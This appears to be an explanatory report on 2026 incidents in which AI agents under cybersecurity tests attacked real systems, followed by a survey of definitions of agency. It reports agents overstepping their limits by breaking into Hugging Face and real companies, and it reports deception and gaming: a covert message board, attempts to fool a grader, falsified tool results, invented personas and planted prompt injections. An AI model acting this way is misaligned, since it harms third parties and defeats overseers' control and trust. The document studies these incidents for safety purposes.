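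In July 2026, OpenAI tested two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 security tasks. Each task requires the model to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a secret string, called the flag. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests to measure the models' full ability. The attempts ran in separate sandboxes without direct internet access, although the models could download software packages from a store that OpenAI ran. The instructions allowed the models to exploit only the intended flaw.

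Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstruct what happened next. Two of them work for METR and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, mostly with the help of AI. They count each attempt as a separate agent, and by that count OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents.

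Some agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another in the package store, and about 1,200 used it to send over 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, they had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into the programs. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they assumed that a grader would check their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI used no such grader, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

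Instead, they looked for ways to deceive the grader. On 10 July, an agent found working login details for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next three days, about 700 agents helped break into the company's systems, where they obtained more credentials and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI connected its tests with the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

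If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% used the message board and no more than 3.5% joined the attack. These figures are weak evidence of how many agents would have refused, because most of the agents that didn't join probably never found the board. Of 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, over 90% joined. The investigators describe one that refused outright because it judged the activity malicious. In another case, an agent asked on the board whether to email a dataset's owner for access, and a second agent vetoed this as social engineering. None of the agents alerted a human, and only three to six seem to have considered it.

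### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into three real organisations during six of the 141,006 test runs the company reviewed. In each run, the model's task was to break into a fictional target and find a flag. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access but set no limits on where to look. The machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests.

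The three models involved behaved differently. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It eventually concluded in its reasoning that the system was real, but carried on in all four runs. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 outside systems. Early on, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the machines was in 2026. An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, later worked out that the target was real, and stopped.

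Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, adds a fourth incident, which the first search had missed. It happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of tests and training runs and found no other case as serious.

Such incidents were rare in Anthropic's testing, occurring in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate doesn't measure how often a model would attack a real system it came across, since few of the runs may have offered the chance. Of the three models in the July disclosure, only one stopped when it found evidence that its target was real.

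### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks in July 2026. AISI had deliberately left internet access on so that the models could download the tools they needed. It had also switched off the developers' filters, and its prompts did not tell the models to avoid outside targets or deception. In 10 runs, models took 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorised.

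| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. It also planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to read them, which is a form of prompt injection. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

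Nothing of this kind happened in 112 of the 122 runs. It happened in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, about 21%, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found them and reused the accounts it had created. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single line of activity.

Unlike some other organisations that looked for such cases, METR (2026) reported at the end of August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has also documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers. These include escapes from test environments, but also faked results and other actions against users' intentions.

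### A goal pursued past its limits

Many people now readily call these systems agents, partly because they behave so much as if they were pursuing a goal. When one approach failed, they tried others over many hours or days. In Anthropic's test, Mythos 5 needed an email address to publish its package and a phone number to get the address. It failed to raise money for a phone number, then found an email provider that did not ask for one.

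The agents that attacked Hugging Face often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One continued, reasoning that the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that might help others. AISI likewise describes deception that emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task, without anyone having instructed the model to deceive. One of the Hugging Face investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot".

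A reader of that post replied that the system may just have been "trying very hard to complete the task". The two descriptions are closer than they sound, since no model in the reports pursued an aim unrelated to its test. The disagreement is about whether a model that crosses known limits to finish an assigned task has gone wrong, or whether the people who set the task made the limits too weak.

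### An environment left open

Anthropic mostly blames the test set-up, describing its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Its models had instructions to attack and false information about where they were. This explains well how each incident started, but explains less fully why Opus 4.7 continued after its reasoning had identified the target as real. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5's efforts to publish its package fell short of ideal behaviour.

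Others apply the same explanation to OpenAI's case. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos called it "more of a containment story than an attacker story". Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's account of the attack, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also failed to act on earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led OpenAI staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were already using the package store as a message board, and the staff let the run continue.

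But OpenAI had not left the internet open. Its agents reached it by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the package store, and their instructions ruled out other routes to the flag. OpenAI's summary of the incident describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". AISI's case falls between the other two, because the test permitted internet access but never called for deceiving strangers. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable within the rules. In others, the model broke the rules even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

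### A reward for finishing

Because an outcome reward depends only on the result, training reinforces cheating whenever the grader accepts the answer. Tasks with no legitimate solution make this worse. With GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group of eight failed attempts at such a task. But if one of the eight succeeds by cheating, it gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38, so the model can learn only to cheat from that group.

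OpenAI found this pattern when it reviewed the training of the research model. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing it. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and earned a full reward. Other tasks were impossible by accident because of broken tools and missing files, and models that got round this by probing the surrounding systems also earned rewards. Such probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model, as did sharing data with other agents through channels that OpenAI had not intended, although unauthorised communication overall stayed roughly constant.

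The tasks in the July test had a similar effect. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have not been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to use the board the longer OpenAI let them reason. This supports the idea that training had taught agents to persist without teaching them when to stop, but it does not prove it. OpenAI did not train a second model without those rewards for comparison, and any agent has more time to discover a message board when a task is harder.

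The agents' apparent motives bear on this explanation. According to OpenAI's technical report, they went to Hugging Face to look for solutions, but Wijk and colleagues conclude they mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. It classified 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts. When it had to choose a main motive, it chose the grader for about 60% and solutions or attempts for about 30%.

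The METR and Redwood account fits the circumstances better. These agents could already calculate the flags, and many had concluded that their tasks had no proper solution, so they saw the grader as the obstacle. A model that works on the grader when it already has the answer seems to be trying to raise its score rather than do the task, as one would expect if training had rewarded scores regardless of how the model got them. But the classification is rough. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, did the classifying, and the investigators did not have time to check its work carefully. Written reasoning may not reveal a model's motives, and these transcripts were also not fully reliable. At least 96 contained tool results that agents had falsified, apparently always as small tests.

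### How to tell the explanations apart

Rewards in training could explain why a model pursues a goal past its limits, so those two explanations can both be true. The open-environment explanation instead predicts that a model with accurate information and clear limits will stay within them. Researchers could test this by giving the same model the same tasks and changing one condition at a time: whether the model is told that outside systems are real, whether the prompt lists the permitted targets, and whether the task has a solution.

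OpenAI reports that a model's tendency to break into out-of-scope systems during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the harness and system prompt from OpenAI's commercial products. This shows that the same model can behave very differently in a different set-up. But the comparison changes the harness and the prompt together, and OpenAI calls some of these experiments preliminary. Even if the prompt has a strong effect, the model may have learned a bad habit in training that good instructions suppress.

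To test the role of the reward, researchers would have to train two copies of a model, one with credit for answers obtained by cheating and one without, and give both the same impossible tasks. They could also give a model full marks for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. If it still attacked the grader, avoiding a failing score could not fully explain the attack.

Outsiders have rarely had the access to do any of this. Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded how its behaviour arose in training. METR has since called for independent investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its internal tools and allowed them to publish findings about incidents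 without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. The arrangement does not cover the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI shut down in July.

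## Definitions under which a tool loop is an agent

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack counted every attempt at a task as a separate agent. By that count, an agent is one run of a tool loop, which starts when the harness sends the prompt and ends when the harness stops the model. Most people who build such systems use the word roughly this way, but they disagree about what a system needs to qualify. Some require a loop, and others require independence, control over the next step, or an effect on the world.

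### Tools in a loop

Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about large language models (LLMs), gave this definition in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025): "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". He had long hesitated to use the word because people rarely meant the same thing by it. He once collected 211 definitions on Twitter and used Google's Gemini to sort them into 13 groups. By September 2025 he found he could say "agent" to other developers without having to explain it.

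The parts of Willison's definition match the program from Search-R1. The search engine is the tool, the `while` statement is the loop, and the goal is little more than a prompt and a condition for stopping. Willison considered adding that a user sets the goal, but left this out because one model can give another its task. He also saw no need to mention memory, since the history of calls and results already serves as short-term memory.

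The definition fits systems better than single runs. Qwen3-30B made practically no tool calls on BeyondAIME, even with a Python interpreter, so it counts as an agent there only if access to a tool loop is enough.

In a press pack for its 2025 developer conference, which Willison quotes, OpenAI defines an agent as "a system that can do work independently on behalf of the user". The definition does not mention models, tools or loops. It also covers a bank's standing order, which does work independently for a customer, unless "independently" means choosing how to do the work. Willison finds the wording vague, and OpenAI's product names don't clarify it, because in 2025 the company used "agent" both for a ChatGPT feature that operates a web browser and for a software library for building tool loops.

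### Who chooses the next step

Anthropic's post *Building effective agents*, from December 2024, divides what it calls "agentic systems" into workflows and agents. In a workflow, code written in advance sets the order in which models and tools run, while in an agent, models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Willison, in a short note also titled *Building effective agents*, praised the post for stating a definition at the start and keeping to it.

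Retrieval-augmented generation has its steps fixed in code, and its whole program fits in two lines:

```
passages = search(question)
answer = model(question, passages)
```

A tool loop is hardly longer:

```
history = question
repeat at most B times:
    output = model(history)
    if output contains an answer: stop
    history = history + output + result of the tool call in output
```

A programmer who reads the first program knows that it will search once, with the user's question as the query. The programmer can tell only that the second program will take at most B steps, because what the system searches for, how often, and when it stops depend on text the model has not yet written.

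This explains why people saw o3 as agentic when OpenAI released it in April 2025. The model decided in its chain of thought when to search and what to do with the results, whereas in a fixed pipeline the developer makes those decisions.

The same is true of ReAct in 2022 and Search-o1 in January 2025, so this definition does not make o3 the first agent. The definition also doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, because a badly trained model in the same loop has just as much control, even if it uses that control less well.

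The line between workflows and agents is less sharp than the two programs suggest. In routing, one of Anthropic's workflows, a model sorts customers' messages and the program sends each to a process for refunds, technical support or general questions. The model only selects among paths that a developer has already written. In another workflow, one model gathers information while a second decides whether further searches are worthwhile. In a third workflow, a central model splits a task into parts that nobody listed beforehand. The last two give a model some of the freedom that is supposed to distinguish agents.

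Anthropic notes that developers often cap the number of steps an agent can take, and that an agent may pause to ask a person for a decision. It recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, where predictable behaviour matters, and agents for open-ended tasks where nobody can predict how many steps are needed. Agents cost more, and their early errors may compound.

### The agent in reinforcement learning

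Reinforcement learning has its own, older use of "agent". *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) quotes the field's standard textbook, in which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the learner and decision maker the agent and everything outside it the environment. The agent chooses actions, and the environment responds with new situations and rewards.

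A language model fits this description even without tools. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the formulation for a model answering a prompt $x$. The state at step $t$ is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token:

$$S_t = (x, y_{1:t-1}), \qquad A_t = y_t \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid S_t), \qquad S_{t+1} = (x, y_{1:t})$$

Generating text token by token is a Markov decision process, a sequence of choices in which the next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. The environment only adds the chosen token to the text. A model writing a poem is therefore an agent in this sense, and takes one action per token.

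A narrower definition is needed to separate running a tool loop from writing a poem. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of over 500 works, treats a complete answer as a single action, so ordinary training of a language model is a "degenerate" decision process with one step. It defines agentic reinforcement learning as training in a process that lasts several steps and is partially observable, which means the model receives only part of the relevant information. The survey links growing interest in such training to the arrival of reasoning models with tools, such as o3.

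| | Single answer | Agentic process |
|---|---|---|
| State | $s_0$, the prompt | $s_t$, the whole situation at step $t$ |
| What the model receives | All of it | $o_t = O(s_t)$, part of it |
| Possible actions | Text | $\mathcal{A}_{\text{text}} \cup \mathcal{A}_{\text{action}}$, text or tool calls |
| What follows an action | The attempt ends | $s_{t+1} \sim P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ |
| Reward | $r(a)$, once | $R(s_t, a_t)$, possibly at every step |
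| What training maximises | $\mathbb{E}[r(a)]$ | $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\big]$ |

$T$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count less. In the question about the birthplace of Uranus's discoverer, the state includes every page in the search engine's index. The model receives only the few passages its query returns, and it has to use those to choose its next query.

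The two objectives in the last row differ less than they seem to. Suppose that the only reward is $r$, for the final answer, as in Search-R1. Every term of the sum except the last is then zero, and

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t) = \gamma^{T-1} r$$

With $\gamma = 1$, this is $r$, the reward for a single answer. Zhang and colleagues write the discount as less than 1, but *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* reports that 1 is the usual choice for language models. A discount below 1 would make training favour short searches, because at $\gamma = 0.99$ a correct answer would be worth 0.96 after five steps and 0.61 after fifty.

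The number of steps also doesn't separate the two cases cleanly, because it depends on what counts as a step. A 20,000-token chain of thought is part of one action in the survey and 20,000 actions in the token-by-token version. Under either count, the two cases differ because a tool result comes from outside the model. It enters the text partway through, and the model's next choice depends on it. The result doesn't have to be random. A Python interpreter always gives the same output for the same simple calculation, but the model still has to run the code to receive it.

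Cui and colleagues write that this kind of training turns models from "passive responders into proactive agents". The formulas support a more modest claim. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), an attempt begins when the model receives a goal $g$ and a first observation $o_1$. The model writes its reasoning $y_1$ and then an action $a_1$:

$$y_1 \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, o_1), \qquad a_1 \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, o_1, y_1)$$

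The goal is an input, like the observation, and the reward also comes from outside. Calling a model an agent in this sense means only that it selects actions. It need not select them well or choose its own goal, so a policy that picks actions at random would qualify.

### Whether the harness belongs to the agent

If the agent is the policy, then the harness is part of the environment. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) instead defines an agentic language model as the model plus the harness.

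The choice of definition affects how one describes GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, which differed so much because the harness differed. In reinforcement-learning terms, one agent worked in two environments, a description that suits a researcher who wants to know what training has changed in the model. A buyer gets the model and harness together, so the textbook's definition, under which two agents took the test, is more suitable.

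Van Duijn and colleagues also require agents to adapt how they act in response to feedback, and call learning from experience the most important property. A released model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so it adapts only because earlier results remain in its context. The textbook accepts this kind of learning. However, its table of agent styles is looser than the definition, because it begins with a single query to GPT-2, which takes no action in the world and gets no feedback.

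### The thermostat

In the best-known broad definition, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, an agent is anything that can be described as sensing its surroundings and acting on them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) quote it alongside six others in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*.

A thermostat measures the temperature and switches the heating on, so it qualifies as an agent under broad formal definitions. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, object that such definitions include thermostats and potentially even soap bubbles. Some writers accept these results. Willison (2025) quotes an academic definition that lists thermostats among agents, along with worms, airplanes and countries. He likes the software engineer Solomon Hykes's definition, "An AI agent is an LLM wrecking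 its environment in a loop", for combining the academic tradition with the engineers' loop.

Under a 1997 definition by Stan Franklin and Art Graesser, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also list, an agent acts so as to affect what it senses later. A search loop meets this requirement because each query determines what the model reads next, but a thermostat also meets it by changing the temperature it will measure. Franklin and Graesser add that an agent pursues "its own agenda", which would exclude the thermostat and perhaps the language model.

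Russell and Norvig's definition is more useful for describing a system than for deciding whether it is special, and their textbook has further terms for describing systems, including autonomy. In a later edition, which Chan and colleagues quote, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge rather than on what it perceives and learns. A thermostat has almost no autonomy because it follows a rule that its maker built in. If knowledge from training counts as built in, a model that finds an answer by searching is more autonomous than one that recalls it. Part of MiniMax M2.5's BrowseComp score would then not reflect autonomy, because the model answered many of the questions from memory.

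### Accounts that allow degrees

A thermostat and a system that repairs software for hours are both agents under Russell and Norvig's definition, and a yes-or-no answer hides everything that separates them. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, reports that no definition of "AI agent" has wide acceptance. Instead of choosing one, it uses four characteristics from Chan and colleagues, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

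- Underspecification is how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it.
- Directness of impact is how far its actions affect the world without a person in between.
- Goal-directedness is how far it acts as if its developers had designed or trained it to achieve a measurable objective.
- Long-term planning is how far its decisions depend on one another over time.

Their example is a literature review. A person using a search engine writes the queries, picks the papers and compiles the notes. WebGPT could do some of this work given only the topic, including choosing which papers were relevant, so the system made more of the choices and the person made fewer.

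Chan and colleagues separate agency from autonomy, by which they mean running for a long time without an operator. Many factory robots do that, but they work only inside the factory and affect only what they are meant to, such as the product they are making. Chan and colleagues therefore call them autonomous but deny that they have agency. (Russell and Norvig's usage can give nearly the reverse result, since a robot that relies entirely on its designer's knowledge is for them an agent without autonomy.)

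Kasirzadeh and Gabriel turn the idea into numbered levels on four scales. Autonomy runs from A.0, complete dependence on a person, to A.5, no oversight at all. Goal complexity runs from GC.0, no goal, to GC.5, at which a system generates goals of its own. Generality concerns the range of tasks. Efficacy, the power to affect things, comes from a table that combines how much a system can change with where it acts:

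| | Simulated environment | Through human intermediaries | Physical environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only observes | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |
| Constrained impact | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Intermediate impact | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Comprehensive impact | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

The table has no obvious place for a live computer network. The outside systems that ran Mythos 5's malicious package were not simulated, no person passed the code on, and the package did not move physical objects. This gap matters a lot for tool loops, because most of what they can change is software. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the table as a first guide that needs refinement.

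The efficacy scale does capture the important fact that the same model can rank at very different levels depending on its tools and surroundings. Giving a model a tool for sending payments immediately raises its efficacy without making the model itself more capable.

In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) want to measure agency separately from intelligence. Tests of agents usually mix the two because they report how many tasks a system completes. Boddy and Joseph propose three dimensions of agency. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps its preferences and decision-making habits across tasks. Independent operation is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of repeatedly asking for clarification. Goal persistence is how far it keeps pursuing a goal when an approach fails, by other means if necessary.

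Search tests suggest that a model can be persistent without being skilled. In Liu and Zhu's comparison, the least accurate model searched the most. The number of searches is only a rough sign of persistence, but measuring success alone would not have distinguished persistence from skill.

Preference rigidity is harder to accept as a part of agency. Tongyi DeepResearch kept searching the web when new image tools would have worked better. This habit is consistent across tasks, so it should raise the model's agency score, but most people would call a system more mechanical if it stuck to its habits regardless of the task.

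Boddy and Joseph also propose controlling each dimension with a slider. Researchers would look for a direction $v$ in the model's internal activity $h$ that corresponds to, say, persistence, and add a multiple of it while the model runs:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ would make the model more persistent and a negative one less so. They have not built this, and they describe the three dimensions as a starting point. They suggest that a system in critical infrastructure should combine high persistence with low independence. After July 2026, the advice to make such a system highly persistent looks risky, because OpenAI had trained one of the models in the Hugging Face attack to be persistent.

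### Three systems compared

The table applies these definitions to a retrieval-augmented pipeline, a chat model that searches while it reasons, and a coding system that works on a company's software for hours and can release its changes to live servers. The levels are rough judgments based on how such systems work, not measurements.

| Definition | Retrieval-augmented pipeline | Chat model with search | Coding system |
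|---|---|---|---|
| Willison: tools in a loop | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI: independent work for a user | Barely | Yes, for minutes | Yes, for hours |
| Anthropic: who chooses the steps | Program | Model | Model |
| Zhang and colleagues: steps | One | Many | Many |
| Russell and Norvig: perceives and acts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chan and colleagues: underspecification | Low | Medium | High |
| Directness of impact | Low | Low | High |
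| Goal-directedness | High | High | High |
| Long-term planning | None | Some | Much |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: autonomy | A.1 | A.2 | A.3 |
| Efficacy | E.2, through its reader | E.2, through its reader | E.3 to E.4 |
| Goal complexity | GC.1 | GC.3 | GC.4 |
| Boddy and Joseph: independent operation | Low | Medium | High |
| Goal persistence | None | Rewords failed queries | Tries new approaches |
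| Preference rigidity | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

Definitions based on control distinguish the pipeline from the chat model, while those based on impact distinguish the chat model from the coding system. Two people may therefore agree on every fact about a search loop but disagree about whether it is an agent. Goal-directedness in Chan and colleagues' sense doesn't distinguish between any of the three systems, because developers trained all of them to raise a measurable score.

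The chat model is the difficult case. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that something unable to influence an environment is not an agent, and a search tool that only reads web pages does not change them. On this account, the model counts as an agent only because its answer may change what the user does, which is also true of the pipeline and of a model with no tools.

### The objection that agency is a façade

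Gardner and Baulin reach nearly the opposite conclusion in a paper dated 18 September 2025, the same day as Willison's post. They argue that much of what is called agentic AI is a "sophisticated facade". They reserve "agential" for systems that produce and maintain themselves, which at present means living things, and say that "agentic" systems only give an impression of agency. The models transform large arrays of numbers, and Gardner and Baulin think words such as "planning" and "beliefs" add nothing precise to that description. They suggest that interface design and marketing may have made the metaphor popular, and warn that it can lead people to trust a system too much and can blur who is accountable for it.

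Critics of the term "agent" have a point about marketing. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the software company Salesforce aimed to deploy "one billion agents" by the end of 2025, a target that makes sense only if "agent" is defined very broadly. Willison complains that business people often use the word to mean a replacement for an employee, which in 2025 he considered science fiction.

However, the argument from arrays of numbers does not show that the distinction between pipelines and loops is meaningless. The same kind of model, doing the same arithmetic, can be used in either. The surrounding programs differ, in particular in whether the program or the model's output determines the next step. The two short programs above show this difference without referring to beliefs or plans. Gardner and Baulin's standard is also so high that no present software could meet it, so it cannot distinguish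 between pieces of software.

The developer of a pipeline can test each step before release because the steps are few and their order is known. The developer of a loop can restrict the tools and cap the number of steps, but cannot list the actions in advance. For example, no one at OpenAI wrote the step in which agents logged in to Hugging Face with someone else's credentials.

In 2023, Chan and colleagues answered critics who called AI agency a myth that hides human responsibility. They share that concern but draw the opposite conclusion, arguing that people who rule out agency in advance will not notice when they hand decisions to AI systems. In their view, calling a system an agent does not shift blame from the developer to the system, much as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm.

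Willison calls a tool loop an agent but denies that it has agency. He writes that people form their own goals and take responsibility for what they do, while AI agents "can do nothing of the sort".

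## Whether the loop meets stricter accounts of agency

Willison's reasons for denying that tool loops have agency amount to one test. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed others. Some concern how a system responds to change or whether attributing beliefs and goals to it predicts its behaviour, while others concern whether it maintains itself and whose goals it pursues. A model that searches while it reasons passes some of these tests and fails others. The result often depends on whether the test is applied to the trained parameters, one run or the whole system.

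### Adapting when actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change how it behaves if its actions had different effects on the world. By this definition, a company that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change them if customers became more sensitive to price, whereas a rock blocking a pipe is not, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

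Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It slips and moves the wrong way 25% of the time, and the cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. Its chances of reaching the cheese are

$$\text{going right: } 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

$$\text{going left: } 0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.1 = 0.30$$

If someone lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, the two figures swap. The mouse passes the test if it learns of the change and starts going left, but if it keeps going right, it has only a habit that used to work.

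A thermostat on its own fails this test because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its design process passes, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the reinforcement learning training process as an agent but generally not the policy it produces, because the policy is frozen once training ends.

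Kenton and colleagues did not discuss tool loops, but a search-engine experiment by Jin, Yoon and colleagues has roughly the form of a test of their definition of an agent, although it was not designed as one. The researchers changed what a query returned, and training produced different search habits, including almost no searching when the results were random. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, this makes the training process an agent. The experiment does not show that a trained model is an agent, because the tests of trained models with other search engines measured only accuracy.

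Within one trajectory, the definition is harder to apply. Let $m$ be the way the engine responds to queries, $h$ the history so far and $\pi$ the frozen policy. The probability that the model takes action $a$ at a given step is

$$P(a \mid m) = \sum_h P(h \mid m)\, \pi(a \mid h)$$

A change in $m$ does not alter $\pi$, but it alters the histories the model is likely to have, so the model's behaviour can still change. After two useless searches, for example, it may reword the query or give up. One could object that a thermostat does the same when it switches the heating on in a cold room, since both follow a fixed rule for responding to what they detect. However, Kenton and colleagues allow the mouse to learn about a change from repeated trials, and a trajectory with dozens of searches contains many trials. They also point out that people can easily learn of such a change through language,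 and so can a language model.

The evidence from earlier tests is mixed. Anthropic's unreleased research model stopped its attack when it worked out that the target was real, but Claude Opus 4.7 reached the same conclusion and continued. Cheng and colleagues' model kept inventing program outputs when it had no interpreter, so it behaved much like the thermostat with the rewired heater.

A direct test would keep the model's parameters fixed and change a tool partway through a task, for example by making the search engine accept only single words. If the model's later queries became shorter, it would have adapted within the trajectory. Researchers could tell the model about the change in half of the runs and let it find out in the others.

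The philosopher Patrick Butlin is more willing to call the trained system itself an agent. In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024), he argues that systems controlled by reinforcement learning meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency, and that those that use a model of their environment to look ahead can in some sense act for reasons. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) allows that language models may be "a new kind of stochastic agents" but denies that a reward gives them a reason, because they do not understand the reward as a reason and cannot reflect on whether to accept it.

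The objection is correct about the reward, at least in training like Search-R1's, where the score never enters the context window and only changes the parameters afterwards. But a model could still have other kinds of reasons during a trajectory. For example, a search result showing that Herschel was born in Hanover is a reason to look up Hanover's river, and that result is in the context.

### Whether beliefs and goals predict behaviour

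The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a more practical test, the "intentional stance". Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe it as a strategy of treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals when that is the most effective way to predict it. For example, it is easier to predict a chess program by saying that it "wants" to protect its queen than by following its code. Someone who adopts the stance makes no claim about what the program really is.

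A person cannot practically follow a language model's arithmetic. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, estimate that a well-trained person would need around 500 million years to do GPT-3's calculations for one 250-token summary. It is therefore more useful to compare a description in terms of beliefs and goals with a simpler rule, such as "it searches until it finds support or runs out of room".

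The simple rule predicts that a model will search again but not what it will search for. Attributing beliefs and goals to the model predicts this better. If a model has written that Herschel was born in Hanover and its goal is to name the river, its next query will probably be about Hanover's rivers. LiveBrowseComp offers similar support. Very short searches mostly disappeared when the models could not already know the answer, as one would expect from a system that wants an answer and doesn't have it.

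Other results from the same study fit less well with describing the models as wanting to answer correctly. When the researchers removed the documents that supported the answers, models answered correctly less often than they did without tools. A person who wanted to answer correctly and believed they knew the answer would usually give it. The prompt included an instruction to avoid unsupported answers, so the description can still fit if it includes that as a second goal.

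This kind of rescue is too easy, though, because every system with outputs can be described as pursuing some goal, as Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C can be described as having the goal of setting it to 20°C. In reinforcement learning, a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. The intentional stance is a real test only if the observer chooses the goal before seeing what the system does.

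Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also found an inertia bias, in which models judge the same results less accurately when the search appears to be their own. A description based on beliefs and goals alone would not predict this bias, and a rule about training patterns predicts it better. Anyone who relies on the intentional stance will therefore sometimes predict models' behavior wrongly. The bias doesn't show that models lack beliefs, though, because people also judge their own choices too kindly.

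*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) combines this approach with that of Kenton and colleagues. In Ward's account, an AI system has agency to the extent that describing it with beliefs and goals is useful, and to the extent that it adapts robustly across a range of general environments to achieve coherent goals. Ward regards these two criteria as essentially equivalent, but Dennett's chess program is a counterexample, because attributing beliefs and goals to it predicts its moves well even though it can only play chess.

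Ward worries that language models often adapt for arbitrary reasons, such as irrelevant features of the prompt. The tests of when models call tools only partly support this worry. Qwen3-4B kept nearly the same accuracy when a different prompt cut most of its calls, so it reached the same goal with less waste. The 70B Llama model lost more than half its accuracy when the prompt reduced its calls. By Ward's second statement, Qwen3-4B showed more agency than the much larger Llama model in this experiment.

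### Tests of goal-directedness

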